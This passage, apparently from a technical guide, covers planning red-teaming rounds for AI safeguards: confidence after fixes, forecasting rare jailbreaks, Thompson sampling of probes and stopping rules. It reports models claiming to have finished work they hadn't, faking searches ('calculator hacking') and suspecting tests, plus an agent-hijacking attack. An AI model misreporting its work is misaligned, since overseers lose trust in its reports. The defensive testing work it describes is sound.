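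|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail on 1 in 10,000 requests | 75% | 90% |
| Version 3 never fails, but version 4 fails on just over 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Both versions fail on just over 1% | 20% | 0.004% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.679, 0.05 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.729. Only the first possibility meets the target, so the developer can be at least 0.679 / 0.729 = 93% confident that version 4 meets it.

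The clean record nearly rules out the third possibility but is no evidence against the second, because a perfect version 3 would have passed all its tests even if a fix then broke it. The developer can reduce this doubt only by testing version 4 or by finding better evidence that the fixes did no damage. The next table shows the effect of each.

| Confidence that the fixes made nothing worse | No tests of version 4 | 100 clean tests | 300 clean tests |
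|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 73.1% | 88.0% | 98.2% |

Without new tests, the result depends almost entirely on confidence in the fixes, but that confidence hardly matters after 300 clean tests of version 4. Even if the developer ignored version 3's record and applied its original 80% belief directly to version 4, 300 clean tests would give 98.8%. The old record is most valuable when new tests are expensive and the developer has good reason to trust the fix.

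Salako and colleagues suggest basing that trust on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. A developer that found damage from two of its last 40 fixes might claim 95% confidence. But with so few fixes, the true rate of damage could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which covers most of the table.

Confidence that a fix added no new failures should also depend on the type of fix. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, after which the failures should be a subset of the old ones. Confidence should also be high for an output filter that can only block answers, but much lower for retraining the model.

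Worst-case reasoning can also give surprising results. If version 3 had handled 10,000 requests without a failure instead of 1,000, the guaranteed confidence in version 4 would fall from 93% to 85%. The longer record makes it more likely that version 3 was perfect, and the worst case is that version 3 was perfect and the fixes broke it. A developer that could rule out a perfect version 3 would get a more sensible answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single set of starting probabilities is the worst case for every question. The starting probabilities in the table are the worst case for confidence in a 1% limit, but they could give an overly optimistic answer to another question, such as how likely the next request is to fail.

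These calculations assume that every request has the same independent chance of failure, which is reasonable for a random sample of ordinary use but not for an attacker who adapts. They also assume that the developer knows what happened in each test. When assessors aren't sure which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) proposes repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

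### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If a product is already in use, its users' real requests are a better sample of ordinary use than anything testers could write. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that uses them. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the old model, removes the final answer from each and has the new model write another. An automated grader then flags bad behaviour, and the share of answers flagged is the forecast of how often the new model will behave badly in use.

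OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol with ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate its harassment policy. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% of answers in a simulation of GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for Sol, while prohibited mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Either could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories.

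To check the method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 answer its own old conversations again and compared the results with what the model had done in use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. These errors are small, but the check used a model already in use, so it doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

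Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The forecasts were closer than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20, but no better overall on the main statistical measure. They did better where they were most needed, coming closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

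The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

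This method works well when the version changes, because the developer can run the same conversations through each new version and compare the answers. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in this way on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. That difference is too large to be luck, but Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

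A forecast applies only to the model version that produced it. The forecast for Sol covered the July model, not the August one of the same name. The forecasts for disallowed content also cover only what the model writes before any filter is applied, so a developer who changes a filter has to simulate the filter too.

The method is much weaker for attacks. Old conversations contain jailbreaks that people wrote for the old version, so replaying them is a static test that favours the new one. The simulation also replaces only one answer, so the attacker can't respond to it. And some failures are too rare to appear. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss, since the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They suggest sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the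 bias, as in the weighting method above.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Most tests record only whether a probe succeeded, so all failed probes look alike, even though some came closer to succeeding than others. For example, a model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 is closer to failure than one that would refuse it a billion times in a row. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

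They call the chance that a query draws out a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer. With more queries, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise, because there are more chances to include an unusually effective one. The forecast has three steps:

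1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to one query in the planned deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

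If the line fits, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works one time in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. It should fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which means the most effective of 100,000 queries should work about one time in 60. A developer that had sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

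Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

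A tenfold error in the forecast matters a lot when an attacker can make many attempts. If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.1% and the forecast is 0.01%, the predicted chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 10% instead of 63%. Also, most of the tests measured the chance of one exact answer, which takes much less compute than sampling but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the best query would work more than half the time.

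The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. A fix can break the first assumption if the developer trains on the test set. The new version will probably block the ten highest-scoring queries first. Their scores will drop sharply and the line will predict a very safe system, although similar queries outside the set may work as well as before. The developer needs to draw new queries from the same source after each fix and measure them on the new version. With 1,000 queries and 100 sampled answers to each, every forecast requires 100,000 answers, which is feasible for an automated campaign but not for one where people grade the results.

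### From attackers' hours to expected harm

None of these methods predicts how many people will attack the system or how much harm they will do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might estimate this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, red-teamers measure how much time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and an "uplift model" converts that time into risk in three steps:

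1. Estimate the risk if the assistant didn't exist, from how long it would take novices to cause the harm by other means and how many would be willing to spend that long.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant available, first without its safeguards and then with the extra time that the red-team results suggest they cost an attacker.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The result is the risk that the assistant adds.

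The numbers below are invented. We assume that each person who completes the work has a 1% chance of causing the harm, and that an attacker needs 200 hours to find jailbreaks.

| Situation | Hours of work | People willing each year | Expected successes each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 500 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 300 | 20 | 0.2 |

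The assistant would add 0.9 successful attacks a year without safeguards, but adds only 0.1 with them. If a fix raised the time spent on jailbreaks to 400 hours, using the assistant would take as long as working without it, and the added risk would fall to zero even though a universal jailbreak still existed. This gives a specific time target for OpenAI's aim of making jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

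The least reliable numbers are the estimates of how many people would be willing to spend a given amount of time, because red-teaming can't measure willingness. If 40 people rather than 20 were willing to spend 300 hours, the added risk would triple to 0.3. The time needed is uncertain too, since the developer has to guess how much longer a novice would take than an expert tester.

A fix changes only the extra time in the second step, but that number is easy to get wrong. A fix can introduce a new weakness, so the developer can't assume that the 200 hours measured on the old version are a minimum for the new one, and testers have to search the new version from scratch.

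The estimate can also go out of date even if the safeguards don't change. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the 200 hours fall to almost nothing and the added risk returns to 0.9 until the developer blocks it. If the developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards, and it cuts the remaining work from 100 hours to 50, attackers need only 250 hours in total, so more will be willing to try.

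## Choosing probes and testers for the next round

Before round 2 of the invented campaign, the manager has to decide how long version 2 will stay unchanged, when the developer will make the next fixes, what to tell the testers about them, who will test, and how to divide the 1,000 probes. The team can't learn much about any version if it gets a new one every day. It may also never notice a new flaw elsewhere if it keeps returning to the ones it knows.

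### How long to leave a version unchanged

A round has to last long enough for attackers to adapt. Suppose a team needs ten hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. A ten-hour round would end without one 37% of the time, and a 30-hour round only 5% of the time. If the fixes double the average to 20 hours, the next round has to last 60 hours to keep the chance of finding nothing at 5%. Rounds therefore need to get longer as the system improves, although managers under pressure to release will want to shorten them.

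Known vulnerabilities stay unfixed during a long round. This matters little before release. If the product is already in use, the developer can fix the live system at once and leave the testers a frozen copy. The results then apply to the frozen copy, so someone has to rerun the successful attacks on the live system too.

Ending a round early can be worthwhile if one flaw lets testers get any answer they want from the system, because they then have little reason to look for another.

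There is little experimental evidence on the best length for a round. The closest comes from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that alternated between training an attacking model and a defending model. With a switch every ten training steps, a collection of older jailbreaks known as DAN succeeded against the finished defender 22.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% with a switch after every step. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs varied by about six points, so the difference could be chance.

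### Fixing at once or in batches

Checking fixes in batches reduces retesting. If the regression suite and the harmless requests come to 1,000 prompts, checking 30 fixes one at a time takes 30,000 trials, while checking them together takes 1,000. If the batch fails, the developer can test half of the fixes, then half of the faulty half, and find a single faulty fix in about five more runs. Halving works for filter rules, which the developer can switch on and off separately, but not for 30 weaknesses that it fixed in one retraining. Halving can also miss damage that two fixes cause only in combination.

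*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, an early tool for testing and fixing language software in batches, using two loops. In the testing loop, a language model writes variations on existing tests and the tool runs them. A person reviews the few that fail or come closest to failing and keeps the valid ones, which guide the next set of suggestions. In the second loop, the user retrains the system on the failures after collecting enough of them, then starts the testing loop again.

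Testing again after a fix matters because fixes often overcorrect. One classifier had marked neutral statements about immigration as negative. After retraining, it marked strongly negative ones as neutral, and the next round of testing revealed this. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with the testing tool AdaTest as with an earlier tool, and people without a technical background found about ten times as many as with another tool.

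Severe findings shouldn't wait for a batch, but severity can be hard to judge at first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. A developer that postpones minor findings should have someone consider them together as well as individually.

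### What to tell the testers

Testers who know what the developer changed can attack the change directly. The automated search that broke the MELON defence, for example, succeeded more often once it had full details. Withholding the details gives a result closer to what an outsider could achieve, but it may leave a weak fix undiscovered until someone works out what changed.

A briefing also changes where testers look. If the developer announces a new language filter, testers will send more foreign-language probes and probably find more language flaws, even if the filter has improved. It is sensible to give the returning testers full details and a held-out team only what an outsider could learn. Each team should get its briefing before the round starts, because a briefing halfway through could cause a jump in findings that looks like a change in the system.

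### The 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and AISI

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams worked together through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again.

The testers had far more access than a customer. They used unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and they could read OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI turned off account bans for them and could disable individual safeguards to let them attack the remaining ones separately. It also built test configurations in response to their findings.

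AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. Several flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without moderation. Testers who attacked only the model would have missed these flaws.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. Counting flags is a useful measure of progress because it shows how much an attacker would be exposed during the search, even if it eventually succeeds. However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags at any stage, and an attacker with many accounts could spread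 the flags across them.

Weekly contact is a good way to strengthen a system quickly, but it makes the improvement harder to measure because the same testers faced changing versions and discussed the problems with the people fixing them.

### Returning testers or a held-out team

Returning testers know the system, remember which attacks nearly worked, and can quickly check whether a fix removed a weakness or only blocked the version they reported. They are usually the better choice for finding as many flaws as possible in a week.

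After three rounds of fixes based on one team's findings, the system may be very good at resisting that team but not much better at resisting anyone else. A held-out team, whose findings haven't informed the fixes, gives better evidence of how the system resists other attackers. If it does much better than the returning team, the fixes probably generalised poorly. If it does worse, the system may be strong, or the new testers may not yet know how to attack it. Letting them practise on a different product first makes a poor result easier to interpret.

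A team is held out only until the developer uses its findings to make fixes. After that it is a returning team, so a campaign of four rounds could need a new team for each of the last three. Alternatively, the developer could keep one team held out by leaving its findings unfixed until the end, but this is hard to justify if any are severe.

Who does the testing also affects which flaws a team can recognise. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 people, half progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that a filter wrongly called toxic. Other raters accepted the examples twice as often when participants wrote from their own political perspective as when they wrote from the opposing one. For the same reason, a team testing fraud or medical advice probably needs someone who knows the subject.

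Automated testers need skill too, because a model that will write anything isn't necessarily good at attacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and its attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded at most 14.1% of the time. A small Qwen model they had trained to attack succeeded 72.5% of the time with single messages and 90.0% over several turns.

### Known weak areas and neglected ones

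Testers who found many cyber flaws in round 1 will probably find more if they keep testing cyber, but each probe they use there is one they can't use on an area nobody has properly tested. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The gambler has to play each machine to learn about it, but wants to spend most of the money on the best one.

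One approach is to explore first and exploit later. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system for a competition in which attackers had a limited number of interactions with each defender. Its planner gathered information about the defenders in an early stage and used it in the stage that counted. A trial on a small Llama model spread 200 interactions evenly across the system's attack strategies, then compared four ways of choosing the next 200.

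A fixed split is easy to manage but may be wasteful. If one strategy fails 30 times while another succeeds 30 times, there is little reason to keep giving them equal shares until the stage ends.

### Thompson sampling with three categories

*Thompson sampling* shifts the budget gradually as evidence comes in. For each risk category, the testers record the number of probes, n, and the number of successes, f. They then repeat four steps:

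1. For each category, form a probability distribution over its possible success rates, called Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1). With no probes, every rate is equally likely. As results come in, the distribution narrows around the observed rate.
2. Draw one rate at random from each distribution.
3. Send the next probe in the category with the highest draw.
4. Add the result to that category's counts.

The average of the distribution is (f + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose the testers have these results:

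| Category | Probes | Successes | Average of the distribution | Chance of getting the next probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 20 | 6 | 32% | 65% |
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 25% | 33% |
| Fraud | 20 | 1 | 9% | 1% |

The next probe goes to privacy a third of the time, even though both probes there have failed, because two failures are only weak evidence of a low success rate. It almost never goes to fraud, because 20 probes are reasonable evidence that fraud's success rate is lower than cyber's.

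Suppose the three draws are 29% for cyber, 41% for privacy and 12% for fraud, so the testers send a privacy probe. The chance that the following probe is also for privacy drops from 33% to 24% if this one fails and rises to 62% if it succeeds.

The method favors a high success rate, but a red team also wants to find different weaknesses. If all six cyber successes exploited one weakness, the method would keep sending testers back to a flaw they had already reported. Counting only new weaknesses would solve this, but there may be too few of them to guide the choice. As a compromise, testers could count at most two or three successes from any one weakness. The method also ignores severity unless the testers multiply each draw by a measure of harm.

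*Red-Bandit* (2025) describes an attacking system that chooses among attack styles in a similar way. It suggests that a bandit method could also choose among whole red-teaming approaches, including human testers. The counts would then have to account for cost, since a human tester's probe may cost hundreds of times as much as an automated one.

### Old counts after a fix

Thompson sampling assumes that each category's success rate stays the same, but a fix is meant to change it. Suppose that by the end of a round, 60 of 200 cyber probes and 5 of 50 privacy probes have succeeded. Thompson sampling's average estimates of the two success rates are then 30% and 12%. If the developer fixes the cyber weaknesses so well that no cyber probe succeeds, the testers would need about 327 failed cyber probes, a third of the next round, to bring the cyber average down to privacy's.

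Success counts from earlier rounds can also hide damage caused by a fix. Suppose one of 100 fraud probes succeeded in the last round, and the fix then weakened the fraud filter. Testers who chose probes by those counts would hardly ever send the fraud probes that could reveal the weakness.

*Discounting* reduces the weight of old results. If the developer keeps 10% of each count, cyber has six successes in 20 probes and privacy has 0.5 in five, which the formula can handle. Cyber's average now falls to privacy's after only 11 failures. *Resetting* removes the old counts and gives every category an equal chance. This makes sense after a retraining that could have changed anything, but after a narrow filter rule it discards useful information. The developer can reset the category it fixed and discount the others according to how widely the fix is likely to reach.

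Many discounting methods reduce the weight of old results after every step. In *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), a result from k steps ago has weight γ^k, where γ is a number up to 1. If γ is 1, old results keep their full weight. In its simulations, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) used 0.75 for slow change, 0.60 for abrupt change and 0.40 for fast change.

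Those values would be far too low for most red-teaming. With γ at 0.75, all past results count for at most four probes. If attacks succeed 3% of the time, the results that still carry much weight would usually include no successes. Continuous discounting is most useful when nobody knows when the success rates changed. A developer knows when it made a fix, so it can discount earlier results once at that point and let evidence accumulate during the round.

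*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It studies how to order 30 ready-made jailbreaks when a tester can try only five on each request. Its version of Thompson sampling starts from each jailbreak's past success rate, but gives that record the weight of only five probes and restarts its feedback counts for every new combination of model and defence. Past success rates gave a good starting order but became unreliable when defences changed how well each attack worked. Fresh results were particularly valuable in those cases.

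Testers can also decide which attacks to try first by judging how each one works. On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, the share of requests jailbroken on the first try rose from 36% to 39% when a language model reordered the jailbreaks. With a defence that tries to reconstruct the intent behind a request, reordering raised that share by 19 percentage points.

### CART: letting each result choose the next test

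In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) applied Thompson sampling to automated red-teaming at Microsoft. One model writes a probe, the target answers, and a third model judges the answer. They call each probe a round, and nobody changes the target during a run.

The red-teaming system first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that, every fourth probe adapts a stored test case if one is available. For the other probes, Thompson sampling chooses the category, and 55% of the time the system also picks a strategy meant for following up a weakness. Runs had 1,000 probes for text tests and 3,200 for tests of agents with simulated tools.

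In one short run of 99 probes, the initial scan of 12 found no failures. The 13th probe found one, and 58 of the 87 probes after the scan went to the two weakest categories, compared with about 15 under an even division.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with replaying the stored cases unchanged. Across three collections of cases and seven target models, the system produced a higher failure rate than replay for every target that had a baseline. The gap was largest for agents, where replay produced almost no failures.

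The comparison doesn't show how much Thompson sampling contributed. The adaptive runs also used a strong model to write new probes, and no run wrote new probes but divided them evenly. The two methods also tested different things. On the collection of standard harmful requests, the adaptive system also tested for hallucination and over-refusal, and models failed those tests more often than they failed jailbreak tests. For the three abilities both methods tested on all seven models, the adaptive system's average risk score was higher in 13 of 21 comparisons and lower in eight.

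The results give stronger evidence about the choice of probe writer. In a separate experiment, seven models took turns writing probes and judging answers, with Kimi K2.6 always the target. Its average failure rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the probes. With the other six writers, the averages ranged from 12.7% to 25.8%. The choice of probe writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%, though each pairing had only one run. But the failure rate on GPT-5.5's probes still ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge, so a manager who changes either model between rounds can't compare the rates.

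Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no confidence intervals and that their rates don't describe ordinary use. An adaptive testing system concentrates its probes where failures are common, so its raw failure rate needs the weighting described earlier before it can be used to estimate how often users would encounter failures.

### Attackers that narrow as they improve

An attacker can repeat one idea even within a chosen category, and one trained only to succeed will tend to repeat whatever works. The CART system gives its probe writer summaries of the 12 most recent probes and the five with the highest risk scores, and tells it to write something different.

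Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this over 12 rounds of training. In each round, Tava trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for two sessions to attack a smaller Phi model, then trained the Phi model for one session on the successful attacks. Tava repeated the experiment three times.

To measure diversity, he had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Software converted each attack into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. By round 12, this distance was 37% to 39% lower than for the untrained attacker.

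Attack success stayed well above its starting level. Against the original defender, the attacker's first try succeeded on between 58% and 85% of requests, up from 4% or less. Fictional or hypothetical framing also grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three training sessions to 63% in the last three. One run kept a more even mix of tactics, with that framing at 32% after the last session.

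The spread narrowed unevenly. In two runs it rose by 41% and 66% before falling, and no run met Tava's definition of reduced diversity at round 4 or round 8. A manager who checked only the early rounds could have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

Tava decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the spread had fallen below his threshold in all three runs, so the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When he compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, and the intervals no longer ruled out a loss smaller than his threshold of 25%. He did no comparison runs with a fixed defender or a different reward, so the experiment can't show what caused the narrowing.

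Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported the same problem in their alternating training. They rewarded the attacker for harmful answers and for well-constructed attacks. They rewarded the defender for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests. The table shows results for the defender before training and after training against attackers of two sizes.

| Measure | Before training | Trained against smaller attacker | Trained against larger attacker |
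|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests that succeeded | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN jailbreaks that succeeded | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender also refused more harmless requests. Both defenders improved much less against DAN jailbreaks than against HarmBench requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker had converged on a narrow set of framings, so the defender never learned to resist other styles.

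They tried two techniques that encourage a model to vary its choice of words. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or adding jailbreaks from outside sources. They also found that the attacker needed training before the alternation began, because otherwise the defender quickly won against weak attacks and had little more to learn.

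An attacker that relies on fewer tactics over time can make a campaign look finished, because it finds fewer new weaknesses even if many remain. To detect this, the manager can record the tactic behind each probe and calculate the share of each round's probes that use the most common tactic. If that share rises while new findings fall, a different attacker will probably be more useful than more probes from the same one.

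### A budget of 1,000 probes

For round 2, the manager could divide the budget like this:

| Part | Probes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests from ordinary use | 200 | How often does version 2 fail or wrongly refuse in normal use? |
| Replayed attacks | 200 | Do the old weaknesses still work? |
| Adaptive attacks by returning testers | 400 | What can informed attackers find in this version? |
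| Attacks by a held-out team | 200 | Do the fixes work against people they weren't built around? |

If none of the 200 random requests fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 1.5%. The random requests also cover areas that the testers think are safe. Training only on what attackers find can worsen performance on ordinary messages. In the Facebook experiment, the classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained on three rounds of attacks scored 67.6 out of 100 on such attacks, while one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On the ordinary messages, the first scored 83.7 and the second 88.0.

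The 200 replays allow six tries for each of the 30 weaknesses from round 1, with 20 left for the most severe. If an attack still worked half the time after a fix, six tries would reveal it 98% of the time. If it still worked 10% of the time, six tries would miss it more often than not, so the replays can catch broken fixes but can't replace the full retest.

The returning testers could spread their first 120 probes evenly over 12 categories and use Thompson sampling for the other 280, with the counts from earlier rounds reset or discounted. This part of the round should find the most new weaknesses for the developer to fix.

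For the held-out team, five people with 40 probes each are better than one person with 200. Suppose the held-out team succeeds on 8% of its probes and the returning testers succeed on 2% of theirs. The returning testers had more experience and chose weak categories, so this gap would strongly suggest that the developer had fitted its fixes to the returning testers' methods. To find out whether the fixes had helped at all against the held-out team's attacks, the developer would also run those attacks on version 1, as in the attack-by-version table.

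The shares should change with the situation. Round 1 has nothing to replay, so the 200 probes set aside for replays can go to categories that nobody has tested. After a retraining, the manager might move 100 probes from the adaptive part to random requests and replays, because retraining could have caused damage anywhere. Before a release, a larger held-out team would probably help more than another few hundred probes from people who have attacked every earlier version.

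## Deciding when to stop and what to report

The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a developer that waited until skilled testers found nothing might never release a product. The developer therefore needs a stopping rule, chosen before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to stop after the first round in which testers find nothing.

### Why a clean round can mislead

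Suppose that a system fails on 1% of probes and that each round consists of 100 independent probes. The chance that a round is clean is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After every round with a failure, the developer makes a fix, but none of the fixes does anything. The chance of at least one clean round in five is

1 − (1 − 0.37)^5 = 90%.

A developer who stops at the first clean round will probably conclude that the last fix worked, even though the system is no better than in round 1.

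Stopping at the first clean round makes the usual confidence limits wrong. By the 3/n rule, 100 probes with no failures put the failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But a system whose failure rate stays at 3% has a 5% chance of passing a single round of 100 probes, and a 22% chance of passing at least one round in five.

The earlier rounds provide evidence about the failure rate that the last round lacks. If the first four rounds produced six failures in 400 probes and the last produced none in 100, the full record is six failures in 500. The last round's figure is the right one only if the fixes worked, and the clean round can't show that they did. Larger rounds make a faulty system less likely to pass by chance. With 460 probes per round, a system that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing at least one of five rounds.

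### Rules for stopping

The table compares four better rules. Each one can still be gamed, often by people who believe they are being reasonable.

| Rule | What it needs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a final test of preset size | A frozen release version, a held-out team and a written definition of success | Repeat the test until it passes, or decide afterwards that a success was out of scope |
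| Reach a required cost to break | A realistic attacker's budget, and searches that run to a set limit | Search inefficiently, or leave out jailbreaks that are already public |
| Bring the upper bound on risk below a limit | Estimates of how many people would attack and how much harm they would do | Adjust the estimates after seeing the results |
| Require more evidence after each failure | A complete record of failures, and probes that resemble real use | Call the fixed system a new product and start counting again |

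A final test is the easiest of these to run and to explain. But if it finds a problem and the developer fixes it, the developer will release a version that nobody has tested. The developer therefore has to finish with either a final test that finds nothing or a list of findings it has decided to leave open. If a finding is too serious to leave open, the developer has to fix it and hold another final test with a new held-out team.

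A cost rule suits a developer that wants to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, but the rule has to specify the attacker. If it had required a jailbreak to cost at least $10,000 to find, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed against FAR.AI's random search but failed against AISI's specialists, who often needed only a few hours.

A limit on risk comes closest to what the developer cares about, but it depends most on guesswork. In the earlier example of attackers' hours, doubling the estimated number of people willing to spend 300 hours tripled the added risk. The developer should write down such estimates before the final test, and someone who doesn't benefit from an early release should approve them.

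### Asking for more after a failure

The fourth rule comes from nuclear safety. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe tests of software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The owners wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning situations that require a shutdown. Reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

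If the software failed during the test, the engineers would have to fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the fixed software as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that even software nobody ever fixed would eventually pass if the engineers kept repeating the test.

They propose two alternatives. The first keeps the original target, a limit on the failure rate, but counts the failures from every test so far. The second sets a target for future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. The table shows the total number of demands the software must complete, including those from before the fixes.

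| Failures so far | Target: limit on failure rate | Target: no failures in next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the software fails on demand 1,000, the first rule requires another 5,635 demands without a failure, about 1,000 more than the original test. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, the first rule requires only another 2,033. The second rule still requires another 4,627 in that case, so under the second rule a failure always makes the next test longer.

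Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule. They argue that a regulator wants to know how the system will perform, and that 99% confidence in a limit gives no information about how bad the system might be in the other 1% of cases. The second rule is also much harder to pass by trying repeatedly. If software fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and the fixes have no effect, it has about a 1% chance of failing at most once in 6,635 demands, but only about a 0.1% chance in 9,229.

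Neither rule gives any credit for a fix, because the fault the engineers removed may have caused only a tiny share of the failures. But both assume that the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad fix could make the software much less reliable, and leave that problem unsolved. Their rules also require independent demands that represent real use, so a red team can apply them directly only to random requests from ordinary users.

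They give a similar rule for systems that run continuously, which a developer could adapt to attackers' hours. To be 95% confident that a universal jailbreak takes more than 100 hours to find on average, the developer needs 300 hours of searching without a success. If a tester finds one after 60 hours and the developer fixes it, the required total rises to 474 hours, so the next search has to last 414 hours. This assumes the same chance of success in every hour, which is doubtful for people who learn as they work. Even so, it is better than just repeating the 300-hour test after a failure.

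### Releasing GPT-5.6 while testers were still succeeding

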